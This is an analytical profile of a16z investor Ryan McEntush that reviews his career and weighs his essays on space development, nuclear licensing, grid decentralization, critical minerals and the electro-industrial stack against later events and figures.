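# Ryan McEntush: career, essays and investments at Andreessen Horowitz

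## Education, first jobs and the move to Andreessen Horowitz

Ryan McEntush is an investor at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an American venture capital firm. He invests in companies working on nuclear power, the electric grid, minerals, electronics manufacturing and military hardware, and writes essays about these fields. In *The Electro-Industrial Stack Will Move the World* (2025), he proposed the term "electro-industrial stack" for the linked technologies, from refined metals to batteries, motors and chips, behind electric machines that run on software.

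McEntush earned a degree in economics at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He graduated early, and "reluctantly", to move to San Francisco, according to *Ryan McEntush*, the a16z staff profile that is the source of most of what is publicly known about his early career. In San Francisco he worked for Teleport, whose security software controls which people and machines can reach a business's servers and databases. He began in sales and moved into operations, where he led planning and "go-to-market" work (deciding whom to sell to and how).

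McEntush may have had an earlier job at Front, which makes email software for teams. Draftboard's *Ryan McEntush*, an entry in a directory for people seeking introductions to investors, says he started there as a sales development representative, a junior post that involves making first contact with possible customers. a16z does not mention Front, and the directory is weak evidence. It agrees with a16z about Teleport, but it also describes McEntush as an investor in social media and computational biology across four countries and credits him with Replit, Deel and Kalshi, which look like the wider firm's investments. Based on this record, he came to reactors and transformers as a generalist with a background in economics and software sales and none in engineering.

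a16z gives neither the year he joined nor his first title. He was there by 2 November 2022, when the firm published an essay on space development with his a16z email address at the foot. He could have arrived some time before that.

### The firm and its partners

A venture capital firm buys shares in young private companies with money it raises from limited partners, who are outside investors such as pension funds, university endowments and rich families. Most of the companies return little, so the firm depends on the few whose shares it can sell at a large profit when they list on a stock exchange or a bigger company buys them.

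Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded a16z in 2009 with a $300 million fund and themselves as the two general partners. Horowitz (2024) recalled in *New Funds, New Era* that investors then believed only 15 companies each year would go on to reach $100 million in revenue and would drive almost all the industry's returns. A handful of partners could cover a market of that size. By Horowitz's account, software then remade nearly every kind of business, and each part of the market grew as big as the whole had been. The firm responded by setting up separate funds for different fields, each with its own team, because it saw little sense in training one person in both games and computing infrastructure. McEntush works on one of those specialized teams, so he spends his time on electrical equipment and ore.

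General partners head the teams. In most venture firms they decide which companies to back, answer to the limited partners for the results, and often sit on company boards. Investing partners, McEntush's rank, find and study companies and work with their founders, but usually don't make the final investment decision. The division varies from firm to firm. *America is Building again*, the home page of McEntush's team at a16z, lists him as one of six investing partners, separately from the general partners, but doesn't define either rank.

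### American Dynamism

The team is called American Dynamism, a phrase slightly older than the team itself. In October 2021 the general partner David Ulevitch announced that the firm had hired Katherine Boyle, a former *Washington Post* reporter who had become a partner at the venture firm General Catalyst. Ulevitch (2021) wrote in *Katherine Boyle* that some at a16z had spent the last few years looking harder at categories that promote "American dynamism". He meant defence, national security and public safety, as well as housing, education and healthcare, the three sectors where costs to consumers were rising fastest. a16z's *Katherine Boyle* credits Boyle with coining the term and describes her as a cofounder of the practice. Ulevitch used the term before she had started work, so if she did coin it, she must have done so during the conversations that led to her hiring, or earlier.

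In 2022 Boyle published a thesis, *Building American Dynamism*, calling on start-ups to take on the country's biggest problems. According to *From Thesis to Meme to Fund* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2025), the idea spread as a meme and then as a movement before it became a fund. Accounts of the starting date differ. *Erin Price-Wright* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2024), written in April 2024, puts the launch two years earlier, which would place McEntush's space essay in the practice's first year. *How Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, & David Ulevitch Started a16z’s American Dynamism Fund*, a Sourcery newsletter interview with Ulevitch, places the beginning of the fund around 2020. That date may refer to the partners' early interest in the field, because the dedicated money came later. Horowitz announced the $600 million fund on 16 April 2024, as part of a $7.2 billion fundraising.

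The second fund was nearly twice as large. Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, gave its size as $1.176 billion, out of more than $15 billion the firm had raised in total, and Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) reported the same sum, rounded to $1.18 billion. The increase came as American venture fundraising was falling. Firms raised $66.1 billion for new funds in 2025, according to preliminary data cited by Axios, down from $101.3 billion in 2024 and almost $223 billion in 2022. The practice's share of a16z's money was about 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2026.

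| | April 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American Dynamism fund | $600 million | $1.176 billion |
| Whole fundraising | $7.2 billion | more than $15 billion |
| Largest single fund (growth) | $3.75 billion | $6.75 billion |

The sectors the practice covers have changed since 2021. Its home page now lists aerospace, supply chain, industrials and manufacturing, which were not on Ulevitch's original list, and leaves out healthcare. Energy, the subject of much of McEntush's writing, is on neither list. The portfolio companies are connected by their dealings with the state; a16z says they treat government as "a customer, competitor, or key stakeholder". A reactor developer needs a licence from a federal regulator and a drone maker sells to the armed forces, so both easily fit that description. The criterion is loose, and the firm itself decides which companies serve the national interest.

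Ulevitch leads the practice, according to a16z's *David Ulevitch*. He founded the internet security company OpenDNS, which Cisco bought for $635 million in 2015, and his investments include the weapons maker Anduril and the drone maker Skydio. The Full Ratchet's podcast *American Dynamism, The Future of U.S. Industrials*, recorded after the January 2026 fundraising, introduced him the same way and added that the practice invests in companies from their first (seed) funding through the growth stage. Sourcery says he leads it jointly with Boyle.

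Erin Price-Wright, who often writes with McEntush, joined in April 2024, eight days before Horowitz announced the first fund. Ulevitch and Boyle introduced her as a partner who had run product and led recruiting at the data company Palantir. After Palantir, she invested in software infrastructure and applied AI at Index Ventures. By 2026 she was a general partner, according to Milken Institute's *Erin Price-Wright*, and worked on AI for the physical world, including robotics, energy, manufacturing and defence. These areas overlap heavily with McEntush's. Connor Love, a former Army captain, became a general partner only in July 2026, as Ulevitch announced in *Connor Love* (2026).

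### Space as a new sea

The earliest dated piece McEntush is known to have published at a16z is *Why America Must Develop Space, and How We’ll Do It*, an essay from November 2022. In it, he uses the European settlement of America as a model for how an economy could grow beyond Earth.

He divides that history into four steps. Governments pay for the first voyages, because the danger and cost are too high for anyone else; he treats the Moon landing as the equivalent of Columbus's voyage. Regular but temporary trips follow. European fishing fleets worked off Newfoundland for a season and went home, and satellites today work in low orbit for some years before they fall back to Earth. Outposts come next, and they last only if they can support themselves financially. McEntush contrasts Roanoke, which relied on London for money and supplies until its settlers vanished, with Jamestown, which grew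 tobacco, a crop that Europe wanted and could not easily grow. In the last step, the settlement's economy is mature enough to provide many of the goods and services it needs.

In the second half of the argument, McEntush traces the space industry's supply chain backwards. NASA, the US Air Force and the Space Force call this chain, which runs from factories on Earth to the Moon and beyond, the "space industrial base". A satellite company such as Astranis might buy its spacecraft bodies from Apex, and both rely on SpaceX to reach orbit. SpaceX buys parts from small, scattered metal shops, a weakness that the manufacturer Hadrian is trying to fix. Hadrian in turn needs raw materials and skilled machinists. Each business becomes viable only once the ones upstream of it work. McEntush reasoned about electrical machinery in much the same way in 2025, starting from the finished machine and asking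 who makes the parts.

The colonial comparison is weakest at the third step. Tobacco paid for Jamestown because ships could carry it home at a profit. McEntush says the space businesses that make money today are satellites for communications, navigation and observing the Earth. These send back data, which doesn't have to be shipped. His candidates for the next stage include special optical fibre, printed biological tissue and advanced materials. Most of these would have to be shipped back to Earth, and he gives no prices to show that they could cover the cost. He does allow for a long wait, as Jamestown came more than a century after Columbus.

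McEntush prefers that the state set rules, pay for basic research and place early orders while private companies do the building. He cites NASA, which in 2020 chose companies to collect lunar soil for it. The agency didn't need the soil, he writes, but its offer to buy some created a market and gave companies a reason to develop ways to collect it. He calls this a public-private partnership. It is also a small case of industrial policy, meaning government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, guaranteed purchases, tariffs or easier permits. He adds that NASA's own designs are increasingly less efficient than the private sector's, but gives no figures.

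McEntush argues for moving quickly in space because of China. He notes that in 2021 China made more successful launches than the United States, though it lifted less tonnage, and he cites a Space Force view that it would overtake the United States by 2045 at the latest. He draws a comparison with the US Navy, which secured the sea lanes that poor countries, including China, used to reach foreign customers without building ocean-going fleets of their own. That protection gave Washington a large say over the rules of trade, and he argues that whoever controls the routes through space will have the same advantage. He points to the Artemis Accords of 2020, whose signatories accept "safety zones" around one another's sites, as the legal opening for mining on the Moon. China had not signed them, so they could not settle the dispute he feared most, in which both countries want the same lunar site.

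### Writing outside the firm

McEntush has a long-standing interest in the sea. According to a16z, his personal blog, Ryanomics, covers lunar colonisation, Arctic trade routes, industrial policy and maritime history. Two of those themes also appear in essays he wrote for *Palladium*, a magazine about governance. The first, dated 19 January 2024 on Palladium's *Ryan McEntush* page, describes how pirates' popularity with ordinary people embarrassed the authorities prosecuting them, who responded with show trials, bent procedure and state publicity campaigns. The second, *Greenland and the Coldest War*, is dated 10 January 2025. Its premise is that melting ice has opened up the minerals and strategic value of the Arctic Ocean, and that this requires reconsidering sovereignty and territorial expansion.

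McEntush's essays for a16z have a commercial side that a personal blog lacks, because the firm invests in sectors its staff write about. In the space essay, for example, he credits SpaceX with taking much of the risk out of reaching orbit. *The Machine Age Fund*, an August 2026 a16z announcement, lists SpaceX among the firm's hardware investments, along with Heron Power, an electrical equipment company he has also written about. In a notice under its posts, a16z states that the views are those of individual staff members, not the firm. It adds that some of the information comes from companies its funds have invested in, and that it has not independently verified this information. McEntush's figures for what one of those companies has built or sold may therefore be the company's own.

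## Nuclear power and the electric grid, 2023 to mid-2025

Eleven months after the space essay, McEntush published *How to Scale Nuclear Power* (2023), in which he asks why the United States, which runs about a fifth of the world's roughly 450 reactors, has added so few since the 1980s. He believes Americans already know how to build and run reactors safely but do worse at project management, financing and policy.

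### Why reactors cost so much

McEntush's cautionary case is the Washington Public Power Supply System, nicknamed "Whoops", which began five reactors in 1973 and finished one. The designs were similar but not standardized, and different crews assembled parts from different suppliers. Vogtle 3 in Georgia began supplying power in 2023, seven years late. It and its twin, Vogtle 4, together cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original projection. Construction started before Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, had finished the design, so the design changed after work had begun on parts that take a long time to make.

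McEntush cites the Palo Verde plant in Arizona as proof that the country can build nuclear plants better. The plant has a capacity of nearly 4 gigawatts and uses treated sewage for cooling in the desert. By his account, it took 12 years and about $12 billion in today's money, thanks to close work between regulators, designers and construction firms. It was under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and in the same decade as the Washington reactors, so federal rules alone can't explain why it succeeded and they failed. This supports his argument that management matters. Elsewhere in the essay, though, he mostly blames "onerous regulations" for long and costly construction. He never estimates how much of the extra cost comes from regulation and how much from mismanagement, which is the only part a developer can fix.

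McEntush writes that new American plants cost over $10,000 per kilowatt of capacity, and that the Department of Energy thinks this must fall to about $3,600 before nuclear power can spread widely. For a one-gigawatt plant, that means a drop from about $10 billion to $3.6 billion, or 64 per cent. He expects much of the saving to come from building the same design repeatedly. The number of plants needed depends on how fast builders learn. If every doubling of the number built cut the cost by a fifth, the 24th plant would reach the target, but if each doubling cut it by only a tenth, it would take more than 800 plants.

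His Palo Verde figures come to $3,000 per kilowatt, already below the target. He doesn't say whether they include interest, which the owner has to pay but the usual "overnight" cost of a plant leaves out. If they don't, interest at 5 per cent a year on spending spread evenly over 12 years would raise the cost to about $4,100 per kilowatt.

His land figure is harder to defend. He says a nuclear plant produces over 57,000 megawatt-hours per acre, compared with 200 for solar. Palo Verde would produce about 31.5 million megawatt-hours a year if it ran 90 per cent of the time. Its site covers some 4,000 acres, so it would produce roughly 7,900 per acre, about a seventh of his figure. He may be counting only the ground under the buildings. Even if the whole site is counted, nuclear power needs about a fortieth of the land that solar does, so his conclusion holds.

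### Radiation and waste

Regulators assume that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. This assumption, the linear no-threshold model, underlies the rule that plants must keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". McEntush objects that nobody has clearly defined "reasonably" and that there is significant evidence for a safe dose, though he doesn't describe that evidence. He adds that people accept extra radiation without similar precautions when they fly or live at high altitude.

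The best defence of the model is that small risks are very hard to measure. Cancer is so common that a study would need an enormous number of people to detect the few cases a tiny dose might add, and failing to find them wouldn't show that the dose was safe. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2006 and judged it consistent with the linear model. A regulator who wrongly assumed a threshold would also expose neighbours to a risk they never agreed to. But part of McEntush's complaint holds even if the model is correct, because a tiny dose would then carry a tiny risk, and somebody would still have to decide how much money it is worth spending to remove it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to reconsider both the model and the "reasonably achievable" standard.

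McEntush argues that nuclear waste is manageable because there is so little of it. A 1-gigawatt plant uses about 25 tonnes of fuel a year, or some 600 gallons, and about 3 per cent of that becomes fission products. Plants keep the spent fuel in pools and later in dry casks, which he calls perfectly safe to stand beside. A critic can accept all this and still worry about how long the waste lasts. Spent fuel contains plutonium, americium and curium, some with half-lives of thousands of years, and someone has to own and guard the casks for as long as they remain in use. The proposed national store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada has never opened. McEntush answers that most of the radiation is gone within a couple of hundred years, and that France already recycles spent fuel. The French process separates out plutonium, a weapons material, which he doesn't discuss as a drawback, and leaves waste that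 still needs disposal. He concedes that a larger American fleet would probably need a central store.

### Licensing and the first microreactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors. Under its oldest set of rules, Part 50, a developer applies separately to build and to operate. Part 52, introduced in 1989, combines the two licences and lets several projects use one certified design. This saves time unless the design has to change, as it did when the NRC required Westinghouse to alter the model used at Vogtle. A third set, Part 53, meant for advanced reactors, was still a draft in 2023. The NRC expected to finish it in 2025, but McEntush wasn't sure it would be any simpler.

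New designs face what he calls a catch-22: the NRC wants operating data before it approves a reactor, but the developer can't collect that data without approval. He describes several ways around this. A company can build its first reactor abroad, or put a test unit in a university or national laboratory. At a national laboratory, the Department of Energy can approve the test instead of the NRC. The armed forces are also a possible first customer, because they have long experience with reactors and can bypass bureaucratic hurdles for national security projects. They also have a reason to pay more, since diesel delivered to a remote base can cost hundreds of dollars a gallon once transport is included.

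The federal government has since adopted much of this approach. According to World Nuclear News' *Kaleidos microreactor to start up at test bed 'in days'* (2026), an executive order of May 2025 set a goal for three test reactors to reach criticality, the point where a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026 under Department of Energy approval. Four reactors met that deadline, but they are far from being working power stations. The Department of Energy describes the test by Antares, one of the developers, as a "zero-power" demonstration, meaning that the core sustained a reaction without producing useful heat.

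In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026), in *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, announced that applicants for a commercial licence could use results from reactors tested under the energy and defence departments. They must still meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial one. The new rule amends Part 53, so Part 53 was no longer a draft by then. Developers still can't treat the rules as settled, because in July the NRC had proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called it possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation.

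Radiant is the only start-up whose reactor McEntush describes in any detail. He doesn't mention in the essay that a16z is an investor in the company. Radiant's microreactor, Kaleidos, is small enough for a truck to carry. Helium cools the core, and the fuel is TRISO, tiny particles with coatings that trap radioactive fission products. Kaleidos should generate about 1 megawatt of electricity from 3 megawatts of heat.

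In August 2026, Radiant sent its Kaleidos microreactor more than 1,000 miles by trailer from California to Idaho National Laboratory (World Nuclear News, *Kaleidos microreactor begins journey to Idaho*, 2026). The Department of Energy authorised start-up on 4 December (Joule Post, *DOE Clears Radiant's 1 MW Kaleidos Microreactor for Startup at Idaho Lab*, 2026). World Nuclear News reported that by 7 December fuel loading was half done and Radiant expected criticality within days. After that, the company plans to raise the power in stages and then run the reactor at full power for at least 150 hours without operator intervention.

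Radiant (2026) announced in October that the Navy had also chosen Kaleidos for a weapons station at Crane, Indiana. The Army has a five-year programme worth up to $2.2 billion for more than 20 microreactors (Patel, *U.S. Army Mobilizes $2.2B Janus Program*, 2026). Radiant is also fitting out a California factory to assemble its first commercial units (World Nuclear News, *Radiant expands facilities to support microreactor deployment*, 2026).

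These events support McEntush's account of how a new design gets its first test, but not yet his claim that such tests speed up commercial approval, because Radiant has been in pre-application talks with the NRC since 2022 and its reactor hasn't produced any data yet. One objection to relying on the Department of Energy is that it promotes nuclear power as well as approving the tests. Congress split those two jobs in 1974, when it created the NRC, because it didn't trust one agency to do both.

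Price is also an open question. McEntush admits that large plants benefit from economies of scale and that small ones will struggle to compete in wholesale power markets until their makers cut unit costs. Factories could achieve those savings sooner with small reactors, because it takes 1,000 units the size of Kaleidos to match one gigawatt-scale plant. But a Navy order is weak evidence of what a utility would pay.

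### Decentralizing the grid

In *Decentralizing the Electric Grid*, published in the spring of 2024, McEntush (2024) expected American electricity demand to nearly double by 2040. He thought the country could meet much of the growth by generating and storing power close to where people use it. The main advantage he saw was avoiding long power lines, as a reactor beside a factory does.

He starts with the interconnection queue, the list of power projects waiting for permission to connect to the grid. The grid operator studies whether the local network can take each project's power and what upgrades the developer must pay for. Developers often don't know the cost in advance, so they file several speculative applications and withdraw the expensive ones, which disrupts the studies of other projects in the queue. More than 2,000 gigawatts were waiting when he wrote, against 1,200 gigawatts of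 installed capacity nationwide. Historically, only 10 to 20 per cent of queued projects have come into service, so the queue might yield 200 to 400 gigawatts, or between a sixth and a third of existing capacity. The increase in electricity produced would be proportionally smaller, because much of the queue is solar power, which produces nothing at night.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,600 gigawatts in the queue at the end of 2023 and about 2,300 a year later. McEntush praised Texas's grid operator for connecting projects quickly and disconnecting them if they threaten reliability. But the investor Diamandis (2026) wrote in his August 2026 newsletter, *Everything in Tech Gets Faster. The Grid Doesn't*, that a new request in Texas meant waiting until 2032. The newsletter is a weak source for the exact date, but a wait anywhere near that long would undermine the case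 for Texas's approach.

McEntush then discusses household electricity bills, which cover both generation and delivery. Cheap gas and renewables have lowered generation costs, but delivery costs have risen by much more. Utilities earn a fixed return on what they build, so they have little reason to economise. Lines to distant wind and solar farms are partly idle when there is too little wind or sun, and engineers must size the whole network for a few hours of peak demand. The price of large transformers had risen 400 per cent, and delivery took more than a year. If wealthy customers respond by installing solar panels and batteries and leaving the grid, those who remain must share its fixed costs, which pushes more of them to leave. McEntush calls this a "death spiral" and says some people already see one in Hawaii.

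Intermittent supply makes the grid harder to run because generation has to match demand at every moment to hold the American grid at 60 cycles a second. In California, solar output drops sharply at dusk just as people get home, and operators must bring on over 20 gigawatts from other sources. At other hours the state has too much power, and in 2022 it left 2,400 gigawatt-hours unused. McEntush wants far more storage to even out supply, and software that can coordinate thousands of small devices. He sorts the technology for this "smart grid" into three groups.

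| Group | Where it sits | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead of the meter | The utility's side | better conductors, solid-state transformers, large-scale storage |
| Behind the meter | The customer's side | rooftop solar, home batteries, heat pumps, microreactors |
| Grid software | Across both | forecasting, interconnection planning, virtual power plants |

A virtual power plant is a group of many devices, such as car chargers and thermostats, that an operator controls together to do the job of a power station.

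The strongest argument for long-distance lines is that bad weather is local. A calm, cloudy week can idle wind turbines and solar panels across one region while the next has power to spare. Without a line to import that surplus, local batteries would have to cover the whole shortfall. In February 2021, a freeze shut down power plants across Texas, and the state's largely separate grid could import very little. McEntush cites a Department of Energy finding that, with high growth in demand, transmission between regions would have to increase by 412 per cent by 2035, and transmission within them by 128 per cent. He takes this as a sign of how hard the task is and looks for ways to avoid it, but it is also a measure of what the country would lose by not building the lines. He partly agrees, writing that the central grid must grow too, with local networks spreading around it.

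He ends by appealing to entrepreneurs. He thinks policy can help, but he trusts the private sector and "free-markets" to make the decentralized grid work better than the old one. That is in some tension with the nuclear essay, where a government laboratory and the armed forces give new reactors their start.

### Electricity for AI and the July 2025 podcast

In 2023 McEntush mentioned AI only briefly, as one reason data centres would pay extra for steady power. By April 2024 he listed it first among the causes of rising demand, ahead of returning factories and the switch to electric machines. He noted that Amazon and Microsoft were already pursuing nuclear-powered data centres, and he expected the heaviest users of electricity to go furthest in generating their own.

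McEntush's land figures help explain why he wants reactors for on-site power. A data centre drawing one gigawatt around the clock uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At 200 megawatt-hours per acre, solar panels would need about 44,000 acres to supply it, or nearly 70 square miles, which is too much land for an on-site plant. Others propose avoiding the queue with different machines. An article in Fortune (2026) promotes linear generators, compact fuel-fed units that a company can install in months. Diamandis puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at roughly $50 billion, including $35 billion for chips, and argues that AI companies would gladly pay double for electricity that was available immediately. If he is right, they will generate their own power, as McEntush predicted, but they will choose whichever source is available first, which is unlikely to be a reactor without a commercial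 licence.

McEntush discussed the grid again in July 2025 on the firm's podcast, with his colleagues David Ulevitch and Erin Price-Wright. The programme notes for *America's Energy Problem* (Ulevitch, Price-Wright and McEntush, 2025) list AI, electric vehicles, manufacturing and data centres as the sources of new demand, and announce a discussion of how AI both strains the grid and helps to run it. According to the notes, American energy use per person peaked in 1973 and has been flat since, while China's has grown ninefold. That comparison covers all energy, including petrol and heating fuel, so it is poor evidence about the electric grid.

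McEntush took a clearer position on AI's demand in February 2026, when a16z announced its investment in Heron Power, a maker of solid-state transformers. In *Investing in Heron Power*, Price-Wright and McEntush (2026) wrote of "AI's insatiable need for power" and described a common public fear that AI companies will build new private microgrids while everyone else relies on the ageing public grid. They rejected a years-long transformer backlog as a reason to leave the public grid unrepaired. In 2024 McEntush had welcomed the move towards self-generation but also warned about what could happen to the customers left behind.

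## Minerals, the electro-industrial stack and the missing suppliers, May 2025 to January 2026

New power lines, batteries and transformers all need metal. In May 2025, two months before the grid podcast, *It's Time to Mine* (McEntush and Price-Wright, 2025) discussed "critical minerals" such as lithium, cobalt and the rare earths, which industry and the armed forces can't easily replace and whose supply is fragile. It argued that the ore often isn't scarce, and that the United States is mainly short of companies that can mine and refine it quickly.

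### Mining and refining

The essay follows minerals through four stages. Small companies called juniors look for deposits, and most of their targets fail. Large mining companies, called majors, spend years or decades turning a good deposit into a mine. Refineries purify the mine's output, and specialist factories turn the metal into magnets, battery materials and alloys.

McEntush and Price-Wright see refining as the main bottleneck. Rare earths are so chemically similar that a plant may need hundreds of rounds of solvent extraction to separate them. A refinery also needs a steady supply of ore, and many projects fail because they have neither their own mine nor an offtake agreement, a binding contract to buy a mine's future output. China controls most of the world's refining of lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and rare earths, so a new mine elsewhere may still have to sell to Chinese refiners.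 American refineries would only move the chokepoint to the next stage if the magnets still came from China.

Their model is Ganfeng Lithium, a Chinese company that began as a refiner and later moved into mining to secure its supply. It adopted new refining methods early and used them at full scale instead of running long pilots. They also treat Ganfeng as a warning, because it expanded across distant sites that were hard to manage and had no protection against a fall in the lithium price. When the price fell, the company lost over 75 per cent of its market value.

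McEntush and Price-Wright want an American company that mines, refines and writes its own software. They doubt that the existing majors can do this, because most are fifty or a hundred years old and resist change, and some of the industry's consultants still use Windows XP. They conclude that "vertical integration is no longer optional", meaning the winners will own several successive stages of production. Ganfeng's fall shows a limit of this strategy, because a company that owns both a mine and a refinery no longer has to negotiate for ore but still sells the finished metal at the world price. McEntush and Price-Wright would reduce this price risk by signing long-term contracts with customers and producing several metals.

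### What Mariana Minerals has delivered

On 21 July 2025 a16z announced an investment in Mariana Minerals, a start-up that fitted this description. Price-Wright and McEntush (2025), in *Investing in Mariana Minerals*, wrote that the company would design, finance, build and run mines and refineries on its own software. Its chief executive, Turner Caldwell, had led Tesla's metals and minerals team. They wrote that established companies take 12 years to bring a single lithium project into production, while Mariana planned 10 mineral projects in 10 years. It had lithium, copper and nickel sites under development and expected its first refined product by the end of 2025. a16z and others provided $85 million in initial funding, according to Mining Magazine's *Silicon Valley considers other critical minerals*. Two days after the announcement, in the podcast episode *Critical Minerals*, Price-Wright,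 McEntush and Caldwell (2025) discussed why the industry is so slow. According to the programme notes, permitting and building a new American mine takes more than 15 years.

In the last quarter of 2025, Mariana bought the Lisbon Valley copper mine in Utah, where mining had stopped in late 2024 but the refinery was still running, according to Mining Technology. If the refinery produced any copper between the purchase and 31 December, Mariana met its target, though it had not built the refinery itself.

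Mariana restarted mining there in April 2026 and renamed the site Copper One. Under its previous owner, the mine produced about 2,500 tons a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Horowitz-Backed Firm to Revive Idled Utah Copper Mine* (2026). Mariana aims to produce 50,000 tonnes in 2030, some of it from recycled scrap. At the August 2026 copper price of about $14,000 a tonne, that would raise yearly sales from about $35 million to $700 million.

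The lithium project is a plant in Joaquin, Texas, that will extract the metal from oil and gas wastewater. Select Water Solutions (2025), which supplies the water through its existing pipelines, announced the groundbreaking in October. The plant should produce up to 3,000 tonnes of lithium salts a year, starting in the first half of 2027. The nickel site is no longer mentioned, and in August 2026 Caldwell described nickel as one of the metals Mariana would move into later.

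Mariana raised $310 million in a round that valued it at $1.5 billion, according to Garfinkle's *To power AI, Khosla and a16z bet this startup can reinvent mining* (2026). Khosla Ventures led the round, and a16z took part. The company still aims for ten projects, according to Reuters' *Mariana Minerals raises $310m to expand US critical minerals projects* (2026), but now "over the next decade", which taken literally moves the deadline back a year.

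Mariana has one working site, which it bought, and another under construction. Neither tests the problem described in the podcast notes, because Mariana hasn't yet had to permit and open a new mine. The company says its software cuts project times roughly in half, but InvestMETS's *Mariana wants to 'go as fast as possible', says CEO* points out that it hasn't been around long enough to demonstrate this.

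### Machines that software can run

Minerals are the bottom layer of the electro-industrial stack, which McEntush described in August 2025. He writes that manufacturing productivity grew quickly in the 1990s and levelled off in the mid-2000s, while online shopping and media kept improving. He argues that software took over planning and design in factories, but skilled people were still needed to get the machines to run. He describes the "programmable logic controllers" that control industrial equipment as hardly programmable.

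He expects two changes to remove this obstacle. One is the switch from engines and hydraulics to electric motors, which respond faster and more precisely to software. Engineers can test an electric machine in simulation, update it remotely and use the data it sends back to improve the design. *The Electric Slide* (McCormick and D'Amico, 2025), an essay on the same technologies, gives the example of Zipline's delivery drones, which hold their position because their motors can adjust thrust hundreds of times a second.

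The other change is AI. In McEntush's phrase, "language becomes code, code becomes control, and control drives the machine". An operator would describe a task in ordinary words, and a model would turn that into instructions for the equipment. AI also depends on the stack, since AI companies can't train or run models without chips and the electrical equipment that powers them.

McEntush offers little evidence for control in plain language. His named example, Diode, uses language models to design circuit boards, but design is the part of industry he says software had already changed. Mariana's mine is a closer test. Caldwell told interviewers that at most automated mines a person still tells each driverless truck where to go. Mariana is handing those decisions to software trained by trial and error. In August 2026 people still drove a handful of the vehicles, and Caldwell hoped to have nobody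 working in the mining operation by the end of the year.

### The five layers

McEntush's stack has five layers: minerals and metals, batteries, power electronics, motors and actuators, and compute. For minerals, he repeats the May argument and adds newer shortages, such as gallium for semiconductors and magnesium for light alloys. He also wants some refining to take place in allied countries.

Batteries let machines work away from the grid. Cells earn thin margins, and a factory needs years of practice before it makes them with few defects. The Swedish company Northvolt collapsed while trying to reach that point. In August 2025 McEntush put CATL's share of the world's electric-vehicle battery capacity at about 40 per cent and BYD's at about 20 per cent. Both are Chinese companies that supply Tesla. The market is also moving from nickel-based cells towards lithium iron phosphate cells, where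 China's lead is greater.

He thinks America needs hundreds of gigawatt-hours of cell production a year. A hundred gigawatt-hours is enough for about 1.3 million cars with 75-kilowatt-hour packs. He argues that tariffs and bans alone won't achieve this, because Chinese companies often move production to another country. He would rather copy Tesla's partnership with Panasonic, whose experience helped a new American factory reach competitive quality much sooner.

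Power electronics are semiconductor devices that convert and control electric power. Newer ones use silicon carbide or gallium nitride, which switch faster than ordinary silicon and withstand more heat. McEntush believed the United States still had a technical edge here, but China dominated the supply of gallium and was building factories fast. Wolfspeed, the American pioneer of silicon carbide, was in bankruptcy when he wrote. It came out in September 2025 with about 70 per cent less debt, but it still faces the Chinese competition he described.

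These devices matter for the grid because they make possible solid-state transformers, which change voltage with software-controlled switches. McEntush wrote in August 2025 that the United States imported 80 per cent of its large power transformers and half of its smaller distribution units, and that more than half of the 40 million distribution transformers in service were past their 33-year design life. He wants American factories to make solid-state replacements, and the government to create early demand and pay for research. He gives no price for solid-state transformers, which are Heron Power's product.

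The best electric motors use permanent magnets made with rare earths. McCormick and D'Amico put China's share of these magnets at 90 per cent. Induction motors don't need them and are rugged, but they are less efficient. The wound-field motors that BMW and Renault use replace the magnet with an energised coil, which adds heat and complexity. McEntush would use such designs where performance allows and make magnet motors domestically for critical uses. He considers small drone motors the most urgent gap, because almost all of them come from China.

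China is furthest behind in compute, the last layer. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips in America, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and McEntush suggests that China may hope to take that capacity by force. He wants an "American TSMC" and more domestic packaging, the step that joins finished chips and memory into one unit.

He also calls export controls "important levers", and would apply them to chipmaking machines and design software as well as hardware. He admits that the controls have gaps. Chinese buyers were getting chips through grey markets, and Washington was letting Nvidia sell them older models in return for a 15 per cent levy. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has extended the controls to rented computing by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in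 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. McEntush doesn't discuss retaliation in the August essay, although in May he and Price-Wright had noted that China used its control of minerals as a weapon that April. The more the United States depends on Chinese magnets and gallium, the more a contest of export controls will harm it.

### Who had the idea first

McEntush named the electro-industrial stack, but he wasn't the first to describe it. The economist Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, had made much of the same argument on 18 December 2024 in *America is losing the physical technologies of the future*. He argued that electrical technology mattered for national power and prosperity as well as climate. Sam D'Amico, founder of the appliance company Impulse Labs, had also been promoting the idea before August 2025. D'Amico's essay with the newsletter writer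 Packy McCormick appeared one day after McEntush's but had taken a month to write, so neither essay can have been the source of the other.

Smith (2025) returned to the subject on 23 September in *Why every country needs to master the Electric Tech Stack*. He credited D'Amico with observing that a few shared technologies now underlie many products, and he quoted McEntush at length. He also said he had missed what he called McEntush's excellent point, that electric products connect to software more easily than combustion engines do, and this comment is the best outside evidence of what McEntush added.

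*The coming electro-tech revolution* (2026), a blog post that summarises the idea, draws mainly on four sources, including McEntush's essay, Smith, and McCormick and D'Amico's essay. Smith quotes McEntush and recommends McCormick and D'Amico's essay, and McCormick praises McEntush's. Smith discloses that he has invested in D'Amico's company, so the agreement among these writers is less independent than it may look.

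In *Big Ideas 2026*, a podcast released on Christmas Day, Price-Wright, McEntush and colleagues (2025) applied the stack to AI in factories and construction. According to the programme notes, the advantage moves from stand-alone software to complete systems when the product is physical. Two weeks later McEntush asked who would make the parts of those systems.

### Phones, cars and the modular middle

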